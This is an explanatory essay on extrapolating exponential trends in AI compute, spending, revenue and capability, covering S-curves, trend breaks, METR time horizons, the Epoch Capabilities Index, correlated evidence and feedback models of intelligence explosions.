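# Extrapolating exponential trends in AI capability and spending: when convergence arguments hold and when they mislead

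## Growth curves, and the claim that they are converging

In a convergence argument, AI forecasters see several quantities growing fast at the same time and infer that an abrupt change is near. The quantities are usually the computing power that developers put into their models, company spending on chips and data centres, revenue from AI, and the measured ability of the models. The inferred change is a phase shift, in which the system starts to grow or behave in a new way.

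In *An update on AI’s most important number*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, You and Bye (2026) report that OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning about $100 billion a year by August 2026, and that this figure had grown at least threefold a year since the start of 2024. Better models bring in revenue, revenue pays for computing power, and computing power makes better models. If revenue kept tripling each year, it would match the present world economy in about six years. They call this projection very naive and do not offer it as a forecast. They conclude that either growth slows within six years or AI will have dramatically reshaped the economy.

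The arithmetic supports the claim that one of the two outcomes must happen, but it doesn't show which. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* presents the case for a slowdown, which is that every exponential curve in the real world eventually flattens, and AI's will too unless AI turns out to differ from every earlier invention. Optimists reply that it does differ, because AI may eventually build its own successors. Spending had not flattened by the third quarter of 2026. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) puts the capital expenditure of five large technology companies in that quarter at $230 billion, 118% more than a year earlier, and finds that AI revenue had grown even faster.

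### Three shapes of growth

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in each equal period. Its formula is x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T), where x₀ is the starting value and T is the doubling time. The curve keeps getting steeper on a linear scale but is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal factors (so 1 to 10 takes as much room as 10 to 100).

Logistic growth, or an S-curve, starts out nearly exponential, slows, and levels off at a ceiling. The formula is x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))), where K is the ceiling, m is the date when the curve reaches half of K, and r is the initial growth rate. The curve looks like an S on a linear scale, but on a logarithmic scale it starts as an almost straight line and bends until it is flat.

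In hyperbolic growth the doubling time keeps shrinking. The simplest formula is x(t) = x₀ / (1 − t/t\*), in which every doubling takes half as long as the one before, so that the value reaches infinity at the finite date t\*. On a linear scale this is easy to confuse with an exponential. A logarithmic scale separates them, because the hyperbolic curve still bends upward there. No physical quantity becomes infinite, so t\* is a date by which the formula must have stopped applying. (Some equations in which growth feeds back on itself produce this shape.)

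All three curves in the table start at 1. The exponential doubles every year, the logistic curve has the same initial growth rate and a ceiling of 100, and the hyperbolic curve reaches infinity in year 10.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 16 | 13.9 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 64 | 39 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 256 | 72 | 5 |
| 9 | 512 | 84 | 10 |
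| 10 | 1,024 | 91 | infinite |

The exponential and logistic curves are 3% apart in year 2 and 13% apart in year 4. Both gaps are smaller than the error in most measurements of AI. The hyperbolic curve is the lowest of the three for nine years, and it overtakes the exponential less than four days before the end.

S-curves can also stack. If a new one takes off as the old one flattens, their total can go on looking exponential for a long time. According to You and Bye, growth curves are often a series of this kind. Alberto, who is sceptical of endless growth, grants in *Something Has Gone Terribly Wrong at Anthropic* that stacking works in theory, and cites the five decades in which the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. So evidence that one method of improving AI is running out does not by itself show that overall progress will flatten.

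Some sources give a doubling time and others a yearly growth factor. The yearly factor is 2 raised to the power of 365 divided by the doubling time in days. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) gives both. Seven months is about 213 days, 365/213 is 1.71, and 2^1.71 is 3.3, which is the yearly factor it gives. Conversely, a quantity that triples every year doubles about every 230 days. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) counts only the computing power of chips sold in each quarter and gets a yearly factor of about 2.5. Small differences in doubling time compound. Over five years, doubling every seven months multiplies a quantity by about 380, while doubling every nine months multiplies it by about 100.

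### Inflection points and trend breaks

In mathematics, an inflection point is where a curve changes the direction in which it bends. A logistic curve has one at half its ceiling, where growth per period stops rising and starts to fall. In the table, that is a value of 50, reached after about 6.6 years. The quantity keeps rising afterwards, but by less each year. Exponential and hyperbolic curves have no inflection point. The "knee" where an exponential seems to take off on a linear chart depends on the range of the axes. If the same curve is drawn for five more years, the knee moves five years to the right.

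People who say that AI has reached an inflection point mostly mean a trend break, not the midpoint of an S-curve. A trend break is a lasting change in a growth rate, upward or downward, and on a logarithmic scale it looks like a kink between two straight lines. You's figures on chip sales show a downward break, with slower growth from 2024 on than in the surge of 2023. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* claims an upward one, in which the length of task AI models can complete grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since. The same post expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, and if that happened, the change would have been a spurt and not much of a trend break. The two meanings of "inflection point" are nearly opposite, because growth starts to slow at an S-curve's midpoint, while the change forecasters hope for or fear is usually an acceleration.

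Analysts can test for a trend break by checking whether two growth rates fit the data better than one by enough to justify the extra complexity. Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) compared a model with a constant growth rate to one with two connected segments, using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a closer fit and penalizes each added parameter. This method suits sudden breaks, but a real acceleration might be gradual, with no single date to find, as Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges about a similar test on capability data.

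### Measuring compute and money

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Developers often do not report it, so outsiders estimate it, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes how. If they know the size of the model and of its training data, they can count the operations. For the usual kind of language model, the total is about 6 × parameters × training tokens × passes through the data. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are words or pieces of words. The 6 comes from two operations per parameter when the model makes a prediction and four more when the training procedure works backward to correct it.

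The other main way to estimate training compute is from the hardware used. OpenAI reported that training its 2020 image model ImageGPT took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. That chip can do 125 trillion operations a second at its peak, and Epoch assumes that training achieved 30% of the peak. Multiplying these figures by the 86,400 seconds in a day gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

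When neither method is available, Epoch sometimes uses a model's test scores to estimate how much compute it needed. Epoch warns users to exclude these estimates from any study of how compute relates to test scores. This matters especially for convergence arguments, because a compute figure derived from capability cannot be evidence that compute and capability are rising together.

The estimates are rough. Epoch's 90% intervals extend a factor of 3 in either direction for its best figures and a factor of 31 for its most speculative, and the GPT-4 estimate rests on speculative secondhand reporting. For a quantity that triples each year, an error of a factor of 10 is about two years of growth. A decade-long trend can still be visible despite errors of that size, but they probably make a claimed change of pace within one year unreliable.

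Capital expenditure, or capex, is a company's spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* points out that companies define it differently on their earnings calls. To get a common measure, Epoch AI adds cash payments for property and equipment to the value of newly signed finance leases, using the regulatory filings of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. It leaves out the leases when comparing spending with incoming cash, because a lease commits a company to later payments but requires little cash at signing. Both versions include spending on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

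A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, typically by multiplying the latest month by 12 (Willison, 2026). A fast-growing company's run rate is well above its revenue over the past year. If revenue triples steadily over a year, the run rate at the end is about 1.65 times that year's revenue. The gap was wider at Anthropic, whose run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, while its revenue for the whole year was $4.59 billion, according to the prospectus summarised in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Both numbers are correct, but a chart that mixes them will show a false jump in revenue.

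Revenue figures can also mislead in smaller ways. Epoch AI's *AI companies*, a database built mostly on company statements and press reports, distinguishes the run rate from annual recurring revenue, which excludes one-off sales. You and Bye add that when a customer buys through a cloud platform, OpenAI books only its own share of the payment, while Anthropic books the full price. The two companies' combined total therefore mixes revenue counted in different ways.

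### Measuring capability

A single test is a poor basis for a trend line. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon master almost any test, and researchers then replace it with a harder one whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. Two measures are designed to avoid this problem in different ways.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It uses human working time as a common scale for tasks. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Where it has no reliable time, an expert estimates one. Models then attempt each task several times. By METR's count there are about 230 tasks, ranging in length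 from one second to more than 20 hours.

Models mostly succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the chance of success:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the task's length for a human, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. The fitted h is the model's 50% time horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the 80% horizon as h · (1/4)^(1/β). If a model's 50% horizon is four hours, its 80% horizon is one hour when β is 1 and only 15 minutes when β is 0.5. This logistic curve describes how a single model's success rate varies with task length, not growth over time or a ceiling on AI progress. METR gets the growth curve by plotting the horizons of many models against their release dates.

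A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, since models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's odds of success also vary among two-hour tasks rather than being even on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, like a freelancer in the first week, and the tasks are tidy ones that a program can score. The measurements of task length are also noisy. METR finds that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of 3 of a task's "true" length.

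The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number per model, without using data on how long tasks take humans. It covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its method, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), draws on item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. The idea is that if some models have taken both test A and test B, their results show how much harder B is than A, which makes it possible to compare models that have no test in common.

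Epoch AI's *Methodology* again uses a logistic curve, giving a model's expected score on a benchmark as 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))). C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates C, D and α together from the scores alone, without using release dates or compute. It then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

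Because that scale is a convention, it makes no sense to speak of the ECI doubling. Only differences between models are meaningful, and they correspond to changes in the odds of success (the share a model gets right divided by the share it gets wrong). Ten more points multiply a model's expected odds by about 2 on a benchmark called WeirdML and by about 8 on another called ARC-AGI. A steady rise in the ECI, which is a straight line on a linear scale, is therefore not the same kind of growth as a straight line for compute on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI describes an ECI value on its own as "an abstract number". *General capability*, a forum post, argues that, as with IQ, modelling assumptions determine the size of the steps, so ten points at the top of the scale need not be the same gain in ability as ten points lower down.

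### What a convergence argument has to establish

Axios lists electricity, water, the mood of financial markets and public disillusionment among the things that could stop a curve's growth, and each quantity may hit a different limit. Past growth is evidence that a curve will continue, but the first years of the table above show how little we can tell from the early part of a curve about how it will end.

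In You and Bye's loop, the curves support one another because revenue pays for compute and compute improves the models. But several curves could also rise together because one burst of investment is pushing them all up, or because they partly measure the same thing, as when an AI company's bill for rented computing power is a cloud company's revenue. Such curves would tend to fall together too, and it would be a mistake to count them as independent evidence.

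The curves' joint rise does not by itself imply a phase shift. After six years of tripling, a curve is still growing at the same rate, and passing the size of something else does not change that rate. An argument that predicts an abrupt change therefore needs a reason why crossing that level would alter how AI, or the economy around it, behaves.

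## How several growth curves are combined into one argument

The oldest reason for expecting such a level is a comparison between computers and brains. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec used compute extrapolation, which projects when the computing power needed for human-level intelligence will become affordable. He estimated how much computation the human retina does and scaled this up to the whole brain. He then extended the trend in chip performance and concluded that human-level AI would probably arrive in the 2020s.

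Forecasters now use a longer causal chain, in which exponential growth in effective compute (physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it) drives growth in capability and then in revenue. Those who accept this model expect all three curves to keep rising at least until AI reaches human level, because nothing in it would slow them earlier. They can also point out that AI systems with humanlike abilities appeared at about the time computers reached plausible estimates of the brain's capacity.

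The model predicts almost no economic effect far below the human level and an enormous one far above it, but it doesn't specify the shape of the curve in between. Revenue that triples every year fits the model, but so would revenue that grew by 50% a year, so strong revenue growth is weaker evidence for the model than it seems.

### Kurzweil's chain of S-curves

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) turned compute extrapolation into a general theory of technology. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers, which used five successive technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. The doubling time fell from three years (1910 to 1950) to two (1950 to 1966) and then to about one. In Kurzweil's account, each technology follows an S-curve, and the successive curves combine into continued exponential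 growth.

Ray Kurzweil drew exponential curves for computer memory, DNA sequencing and the internet, and expected the "Singularity", a rupture in human history, to come from these technologies interacting, not from computing alone. Long Now's account of a talk he gave in 2005 describes a series of such charts, all exponential, including one for online sales in which the dot-com crash isn't visible.

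His mathematical model has two parts. Computing power per dollar is proportional to W, the knowledge of how to build computers, and W accumulates in proportion to the computing done. With constant spending this gives exponential growth. Kurzweil then lets spending N grow exponentially too, which gives

dW/dt = k · N(t) · W

where k is a constant. The growth rate of W is k · N(t), so the growth rate itself rises exponentially. (The solution Kurzweil prints has time squared in the exponent, which is slower growth than his own equations imply.) Spending is an input to the compute curve here, so the two curves aren't separate pieces of evidence.

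The forecaster Theodore Modis (2011), in *There will be no singularity*, accepts that S-curves follow one another but objects that periods of slow growth separate them. In a later book chapter, *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, he argues that once an S-curve starts to fall below the matching exponential, it has only about a factor of ten left to grow. The logistic curve in the table above is roughly consistent with his estimate. In year 4 it is 13% below the exponential, and its ceiling is about seven times its value that year. Alberto adds that a stack of S-curves must level off once there are no new ones to add.

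Two of Kurzweil's own charts show the pauses that Modis describes, so he and Modis mostly disagree about how much the pauses matter. That depends on the period the forecast covers. A five-year pause would hardly show on a chart covering a century, but it would make a forecast for 2027 badly wrong.

### Aschenbrenner's orders of magnitude

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. Its first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, forecasts progress by counting orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so he could add up the orders of magnitude from different sources of progress.

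In "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that training compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by about half an order of magnitude a year. Combining the two, he estimated that effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, while the models went from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. His best guess was that effective compute would grow by about five more orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000, by the end of 2027. From this he inferred a similar jump in capability, to models that could do the work of an AI researcher.

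Aschenbrenner's third source of progress was "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as reasoning step by step or using tools. On one set of METR's tasks, better tools and better training after the main run raised the success rate from 5% to nearly 40% with the same GPT-4 base model. Aschenbrenner admitted that such gains are hard to put on the same scale as compute, and he left them out of the five orders of magnitude.

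The inputs have mostly kept up with Aschenbrenner's forecast. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. The largest run on its list, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is 12 to 60 times as many as Aschenbrenner estimated for GPT-4. One kind of unhobbling he hoped for, models that think at length before answering, arrived within months, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. The automated researcher, which he forecast by the end of 2027, had not yet arrived by June 2026, when Anthropic still reported large gaps in its Claude models' judgement about which goals to pursue.

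### Anthropic's curves side by side

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, asks how close AI is to designing its own successors. It presents several measures that have risen together:

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Qualification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of merged code written by Claude | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 | Attribution has gaps |
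| Code merged per engineer per day, relative to 2024 | 1 | 8, second quarter of 2026 | Overstates the productivity gain |
| Length of software task a model can complete | 4 minutes, March 2024 | 12 hours, two years later | At a 50% success rate |
| Speed-up of code that trains a small model | About 3×, May 2025 | About 52×, April 2026 | Depends on how slow the starting code is |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26%, late 2025 | 76%, May 2026 | Claude judges success |
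| Better next research step than the human's | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 | Only cases where the researcher had taken a detour |

Anthropic says the training-code multiple should not be read as a real-world speed-up. For comparison, it says a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×. Anthropic also repeated the test of research steps on 127 cases where the human's choice was already strong. In those cases the judge, another copy of Claude, preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

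Anthropic argues from convergence that these curves are unlikely to be S-curves, since every capability it can measure "has so far followed the same curve". Nolan (2026) notes that Anthropic published this argument while preparing to sell shares to the public. The planned sale gives the company a motive to choose measures that make its models look good, though the same document argues for having the option to pause AI development.

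### Curves with a common cause

A better Claude model improves all six of Anthropic's measures at once. The measures are good evidence that Claude has improved, but they aren't six independent reasons to expect it to keep improving.

Statistics has a simple formula for this. Suppose that n measurements have equally large errors, and that every pair of errors has correlation ρ. Their average is then only as precise as the average of

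n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent measurements. Five curves correlated at 0.8 count as 5/4.2, or about 1.2. More curves of the same kind hardly help, since n_eff can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.25 here. At a correlation of 0.3, five curves would count as 2.3.

Correlation between signs can greatly reduce how far they should change someone's mind. If each of five independent signs made a hypothesis three times as likely relative to its rival, together they would multiply its odds by 3⁵, or 243. If the five signs are so correlated that they count as only 1.2 independent ones (n_eff = 1.2), the factor is only about 3.7, assuming normally distributed errors and signs that all point equally strongly in one direction.

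The correlation in the formula is between the errors in what each curve implies about the question at issue. The correlation between the curves themselves is a poor guide to this, because any two quantities that rise steadily are highly correlated, even if they are unrelated. The figure of 0.8 is an illustration, and to estimate the real one, a forecaster could check whether compute, revenue and capability beat past predictions in the same years.

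Two of Anthropic's measures, total code output and Claude's share of it, overlap. Suppose engineers still type as much code as they did in 2024 and Claude supplies the rest. If total output is eight times its 2024 level, Claude's share must be seven eighths, or 87.5%. So most of the rise in Claude's share follows from the rise in output.

Correlated curves can still help rule out a flaw that affects only one of them. METR's tasks are mostly about coding, which AI companies work on especially hard, so *METR Time Horizons* checks the acceleration it found on them against the ECI, a broader index. Progress on the ECI also became roughly twice as fast in early 2024. This makes it less likely that the acceleration is a quirk of METR's tasks, but it is weaker evidence against a flaw the two could share, such as companies training their models for what popular tests measure.

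### Factors counted twice

Growth factors can be multiplied together only if they don't overlap. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train notable models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more. Compute is spending multiplied by operations per dollar. If spending tripled in a year and a dollar bought 1.47 times as many operations, compute would grow 4.4-fold. A forecaster who then multiplied that by the growth in spending would count the tripling twice and get about 13-fold growth.

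For leading models since 2018, Epoch AI splits the growth in training compute into the number of chips, the power of each chip and the length of the training run. Each factor's share is the logarithm of its growth divided by the sum of the logarithms for all the factors. Longer training runs have contributed about a third. Efficiency in using the chips, which Epoch AI estimates has grown only 1.1-fold a year, would account for about 7% of the total. The growth shown in charts of chip numbers and run lengths is therefore already included in a chart of training compute.

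Sometimes two growth curves overlap only partly in what they measure. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its training runs may be growing at a different rate, since at all three AI companies for which Epoch AI made the comparison, the final training run took up only a minority of the compute budget for research and development.

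A directly measured total is a useful check on combined growth rates. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while the underlying computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The extra gain from using the chips better is therefore 4.6/2.6, or about 1.8-fold. Multiplying 4.6 by 2.6 would count the growth in computing capacity twice and wrongly give a twelvefold increase.

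Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* calls Aschenbrenner's breakdown multiplicative, so the breakdown is open to the same error. For example, Aschenbrenner counts a model's ability to take in longer documents as unhobbling, but also describes it as a large gain in compute efficiency. If a later estimate of algorithmic progress included that gain, it would be counted twice.

### Links that are all needed, and links that can replace one another

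A chart of four rising curves doesn't show whether a forecast needs all four trends to hold or only one. If each trend has an independent 80% chance of holding, the forecast has a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of being right when it needs all four, and a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.2⁴) when any one is enough.

According to Axios, the AI industry's bet will succeed only if the technology keeps improving, people want what it produces, and suppliers deliver enough chips, power and data. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, lists four things that together should be enough for an AI to match the brain at a task: about 10¹⁵ operations a second to run it, 10²⁴ operations to train it, as much data as a person sees in a lifetime, and a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. By March 2025 developers had the first three for most tasks, and their training runs had passed 10²⁴ operations about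 two years earlier. AI still fell short of people in many areas despite having enough compute and data for most tasks, so Erdil infers that the learning algorithms were not yet as good as the brain's.

Kurzweil's chain of S-curves is less fragile because only one of the possible successors to flat chips has to work. He lists three-dimensional silicon chips, optical computing, DNA computing and quantum computing among them. Training has some of the same flexibility. Epoch AI notes that developers can use more chips if training runs stop getting longer.

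Making up for less of one input usually takes more of another. Aschenbrenner cites a 2021 experiment with the board game Hex, in which about 1.2 orders of magnitude more compute during play made up for one order of magnitude less during training. Erdil expects the first human-level systems to use more compute to compensate for inferior algorithms, so his four requirements aren't strict either.

Amdahl's law describes the other extreme, where a single step that nobody can speed up limits the whole process. If 90% of a job becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job gets at most ten times faster. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck in its own work once Claude was writing so much of the code.

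Real links aren't independent. A financial crisis would reduce AI companies' spending, their customers' budgets and power plant construction all at once, and a better algorithm would help both capability and revenue. If all four links always held or failed together, the forecast would have an 80% chance of being right whether it needed one of them or all of them. Shared causes therefore make a forecast that needs all four links more than 41% likely, and one that needs any single link less than 99.8% likely. Kurzweil's candidate technologies, for instance, could all fail if chipmakers stopped investing.

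The chance that the whole chain holds is the product of each link's chance given that the earlier links held. If the first link has an 80% chance and each of the other three has a 95% chance once the previous links have held, the whole chain has about a 69% chance. Critics who multiply a long list of probabilities as if the links were independent can make a forecast look much less likely than it is.

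### How the unit changes the shape

Since September 2024, the highest ECI score has risen at a steady 14 points a year. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, 14 points a year equals 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months, so the time horizon grows about sevenfold a year. The same progress would then appear as a straight line on a chart of ECI scores and as an exponential curve on a chart of time horizons.

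Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* takes the logarithm of METR's time horizon before comparing it with the ECI. A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* argues that if AI progress is linear, the ECI is more likely than the logarithm of the time horizon to show it as a straight line, because the ECI uses more varied data. This argument assumes that ability has a true unit, which no one has found.

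Percentages can't exceed 100, so Claude's share of Anthropic's code must flatten soon, however fast the models improve. The same growth looks much larger when expressed as odds. Going from 3% to 80% raises the odds that Claude wrote a given line from 0.03 to 4, a factor of about 130. Because the shape of a curve depends on the unit, it is hard to say what it would mean for every capability to follow "the same curve".

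Smoothly converting a growth curve from one scale to another can remove a gradual bend but not a sharp break. The conversion multiplies the slopes just before and just after the break by the same factor, so the date of the break and the ratio between the slopes stay the same. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a 90% acceleration in the ECI in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's measure in October 2024, and calls the two consistent. Both show faster progress, but if the two scales measured the same thing and the break was sharp, the dates and sizes should match too. The difference could come from noise, a gradual acceleration, or the two measures tracking partly different abilities.

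### Who chooses the threshold

The level of computing that is supposed to matter has to be estimated separately from the growth curves. Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. He expected supercomputers to reach this level by 2010, $1,000 of computing around 2023, and one cent of computing around 2037. The dates span 27 years because he applied the same estimate to three different budgets.

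Errors in the threshold estimate matter less for the date. Kurzweil calculated that a 100-fold error would shift the date by only about six years. If the curve grows by g orders of magnitude a year, an error of d orders of magnitude shifts the date by d/g years. This tolerance for error is a strength of compute extrapolation, but it helps only if reaching the threshold has the predicted effect.

Aschenbrenner uses the same reasoning to justify his timing. Nobody knows how many more orders of magnitude human-level AI requires, but he expects more than ten this decade and far fewer in later decades, because spending can't outgrow the economy for long. That makes this the most likely decade for human-level AI to arrive. It also means that if it hasn't arrived in five to ten years, it may take much longer.

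Erdil uses a similar argument to estimate a probability. Developers may already have used as much as 10³⁰ operations, and he assumes that the compute needed to discover a good enough algorithm is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between that and 10⁴⁵. If developers cover three of those 15 orders by 2030, their chance of finding one is 20%, which he halves to 10% to allow for errors in the model. The result depends heavily on treating every order of magnitude as equally likely.

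In his *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil answers the complaint that a smooth exponential contains no special point. He recalls that the early internet's growth from 10,000 to 80,000 nodes interested only a few thousand people. Growth from 10 million to 80 million ten years later looked identical on a logarithmic chart but transformed the world. He is right that a smooth curve can have abrupt consequences. However, he identified the important level afterwards, from its effects on the world, and no one could have identified it in advance from the curve alone.

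A forecaster who picks the threshold after seeing the curve can nearly always find one that is about to be crossed, because a quantity growing tenfold a year passes some landmark every few months. Aschenbrenner labeled his compute axis with stages of schooling and then with the job of an AI researcher, but the compute figures don't determine where those labels go. His method is less reliable for the researcher label than for the schooling ones. As Erdil argues, extrapolation works best for tasks that AI can already do at least a little, and worst for those it can't do at all. He reproduces a 2016 list of what AI could and couldn't do, and it doesn't mention programming or mathematics.

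### When joint growth adds evidence

Several curves rising together are evidence of a coming phase shift only if they would be less likely to rise together otherwise. Steady exponential growth in compute, capability and revenue is consistent with a phase shift, but also with the early part of several S-curves. If both explanations predict the data equally well, the data don't support one over the other, however many curves there are.

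Joint growth is more informative when one curve could easily have failed to follow another. Companies commit to data centres before they know how good the resulting models will be, so if capability on tests written afterwards keeps pace with compute, that supports the link between the two. Revenue from customers outside the AI industry is better evidence of demand than payments between AI companies and their suppliers. Unlike a chart of totals, these observations test each link separately.

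For a phase shift, the forecaster also has to name the threshold and its expected effect before the curve reaches it. For Anthropic's argument, a suitable prediction would be that new models will improve faster, as measured on a scale chosen in advance, once Claude can choose research directions as well as Anthropic's staff can. If Claude passed that threshold and the rate of improvement stayed the same, that would count against the argument even if every curve was still rising.

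## When feedback between curves can produce a phase shift

Exponential trends that don't affect one another can't raise the overall growth rate without limit. If one factor doubles every year and another triples, their product grows sixfold every year, which is faster than either but just as steady. A sum can be more misleading, because it can look like a trend break while each part still grows at a constant rate. Suppose a company sells 99 units of an old product, growing 10% a year, and one unit of a new product that triples every year. Total sales grow 12% in the first year and 125% in the sixth, but they can never grow faster than threefold a year.

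Acceleration without such a limit requires a feedback loop, in which a quantity raises its own growth rate. The simplest equation for one is

dA/dt = c · A^(1+e)

where A is the quantity, c is a positive constant and e is the strength of the feedback. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c · A^e. If e is zero, the growth rate is constant and A grows exponentially. If e is positive, every increase in A speeds up the next one, and if e is negative, every increase slows it down.

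Solving the equation from a starting value A₀ gives

A(t) = A₀ / (1 − e · c · A₀^e · t)^(1/e)

For positive e, the bracket shrinks to zero at t\* = 1/(e · c · A₀^e), and the formula reaches infinity at that date. (With e = 1, this is the hyperbolic curve from the table of growth shapes.) For negative e, the bracket keeps growing, so A rises without limit but by a smaller percentage each year. At e = −0.5, for example, A eventually grows with the square of time.

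The equation also implies that each doubling takes 2^(−e) times as long as the one before. Suppose an AI system's research ability takes four months to double the first time. If each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, which corresponds to e = 0.32, any number of doublings will fit within 4/(1 − 0.8) = 20 months. If each takes 10% longer (e = −0.14), ten doublings take 4 × (1.1¹⁰ − 1)/0.1, or about 64 months.

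| Doublings | Total growth | Months if each takes 20% less time | Months if all take 4 | Months if each takes 10% longer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2-fold | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8-fold | 9.8 | 12 | 13.2 |
| 10 | 1,024-fold | 17.9 | 40 | 64 |
| 20 | About a millionfold | 19.8 | 80 | 229 |

This mathematics treats feedback as instant, but an AI system takes time to build its successor. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls this delay the generation time, and proves that growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If the generation time has a minimum above zero, only a finite number of finite improvements can happen before any given date.

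A minimum generation time would still allow extremely fast growth. Suppose that in the 20-month example each trip round the loop produces one doubling and takes at least a month. The system reaches that limit after seven doublings, at about month 16. By month 20 its research ability has grown about 2,000-fold instead of becoming infinite, and it then grows about 4,000-fold a year. Growth is exponential again, but almost everyone would agree that a phase shift had taken place.

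### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

The best-known hyperbolic forecast was about people. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in the journal *Science*. They took estimates of world population over roughly two thousand years and fitted the formula

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. The date in the title is the point at which N becomes infinite. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the formula makes the growth rate almost proportional to the population, which means that e is about 1.

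The formula fitted because it described a real feedback loop. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* recounts that the economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that the population growth rate had been roughly proportional to population size over the last million years. The usual explanation is that more people come up with more ideas, better technology produces more food, and more food supports more people.

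Population growth peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2% a year, within a few years of the paper's publication, and has since fallen below 1%. Technology kept improving, but people had fewer children as they became richer, so higher output no longer led to faster population growth. The formula predicts about 1.7 trillion people for early October 2026, but the actual number is about 8.3 billion.

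The formula's failure took a long time to show up in the population total. In 1975 there were about 4.1 billion people, more than the 3.6 billion the formula gives, and in 1995 the two figures still almost matched. The growth rate showed the failure earlier, because by 1980 the formula required 2.1% a year and actual growth was about 1.8%. The good fit over two thousand years showed that the loop had worked in the past, but it couldn't show whether higher output would keep producing more people.

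### Feedback in AI research

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Better AI would do better research, which would produce still better AI. This loop would not cause an explosion if new ideas became harder to find faster than the AI got better at finding them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showing that ideas have normally become harder to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has taken ever more research.

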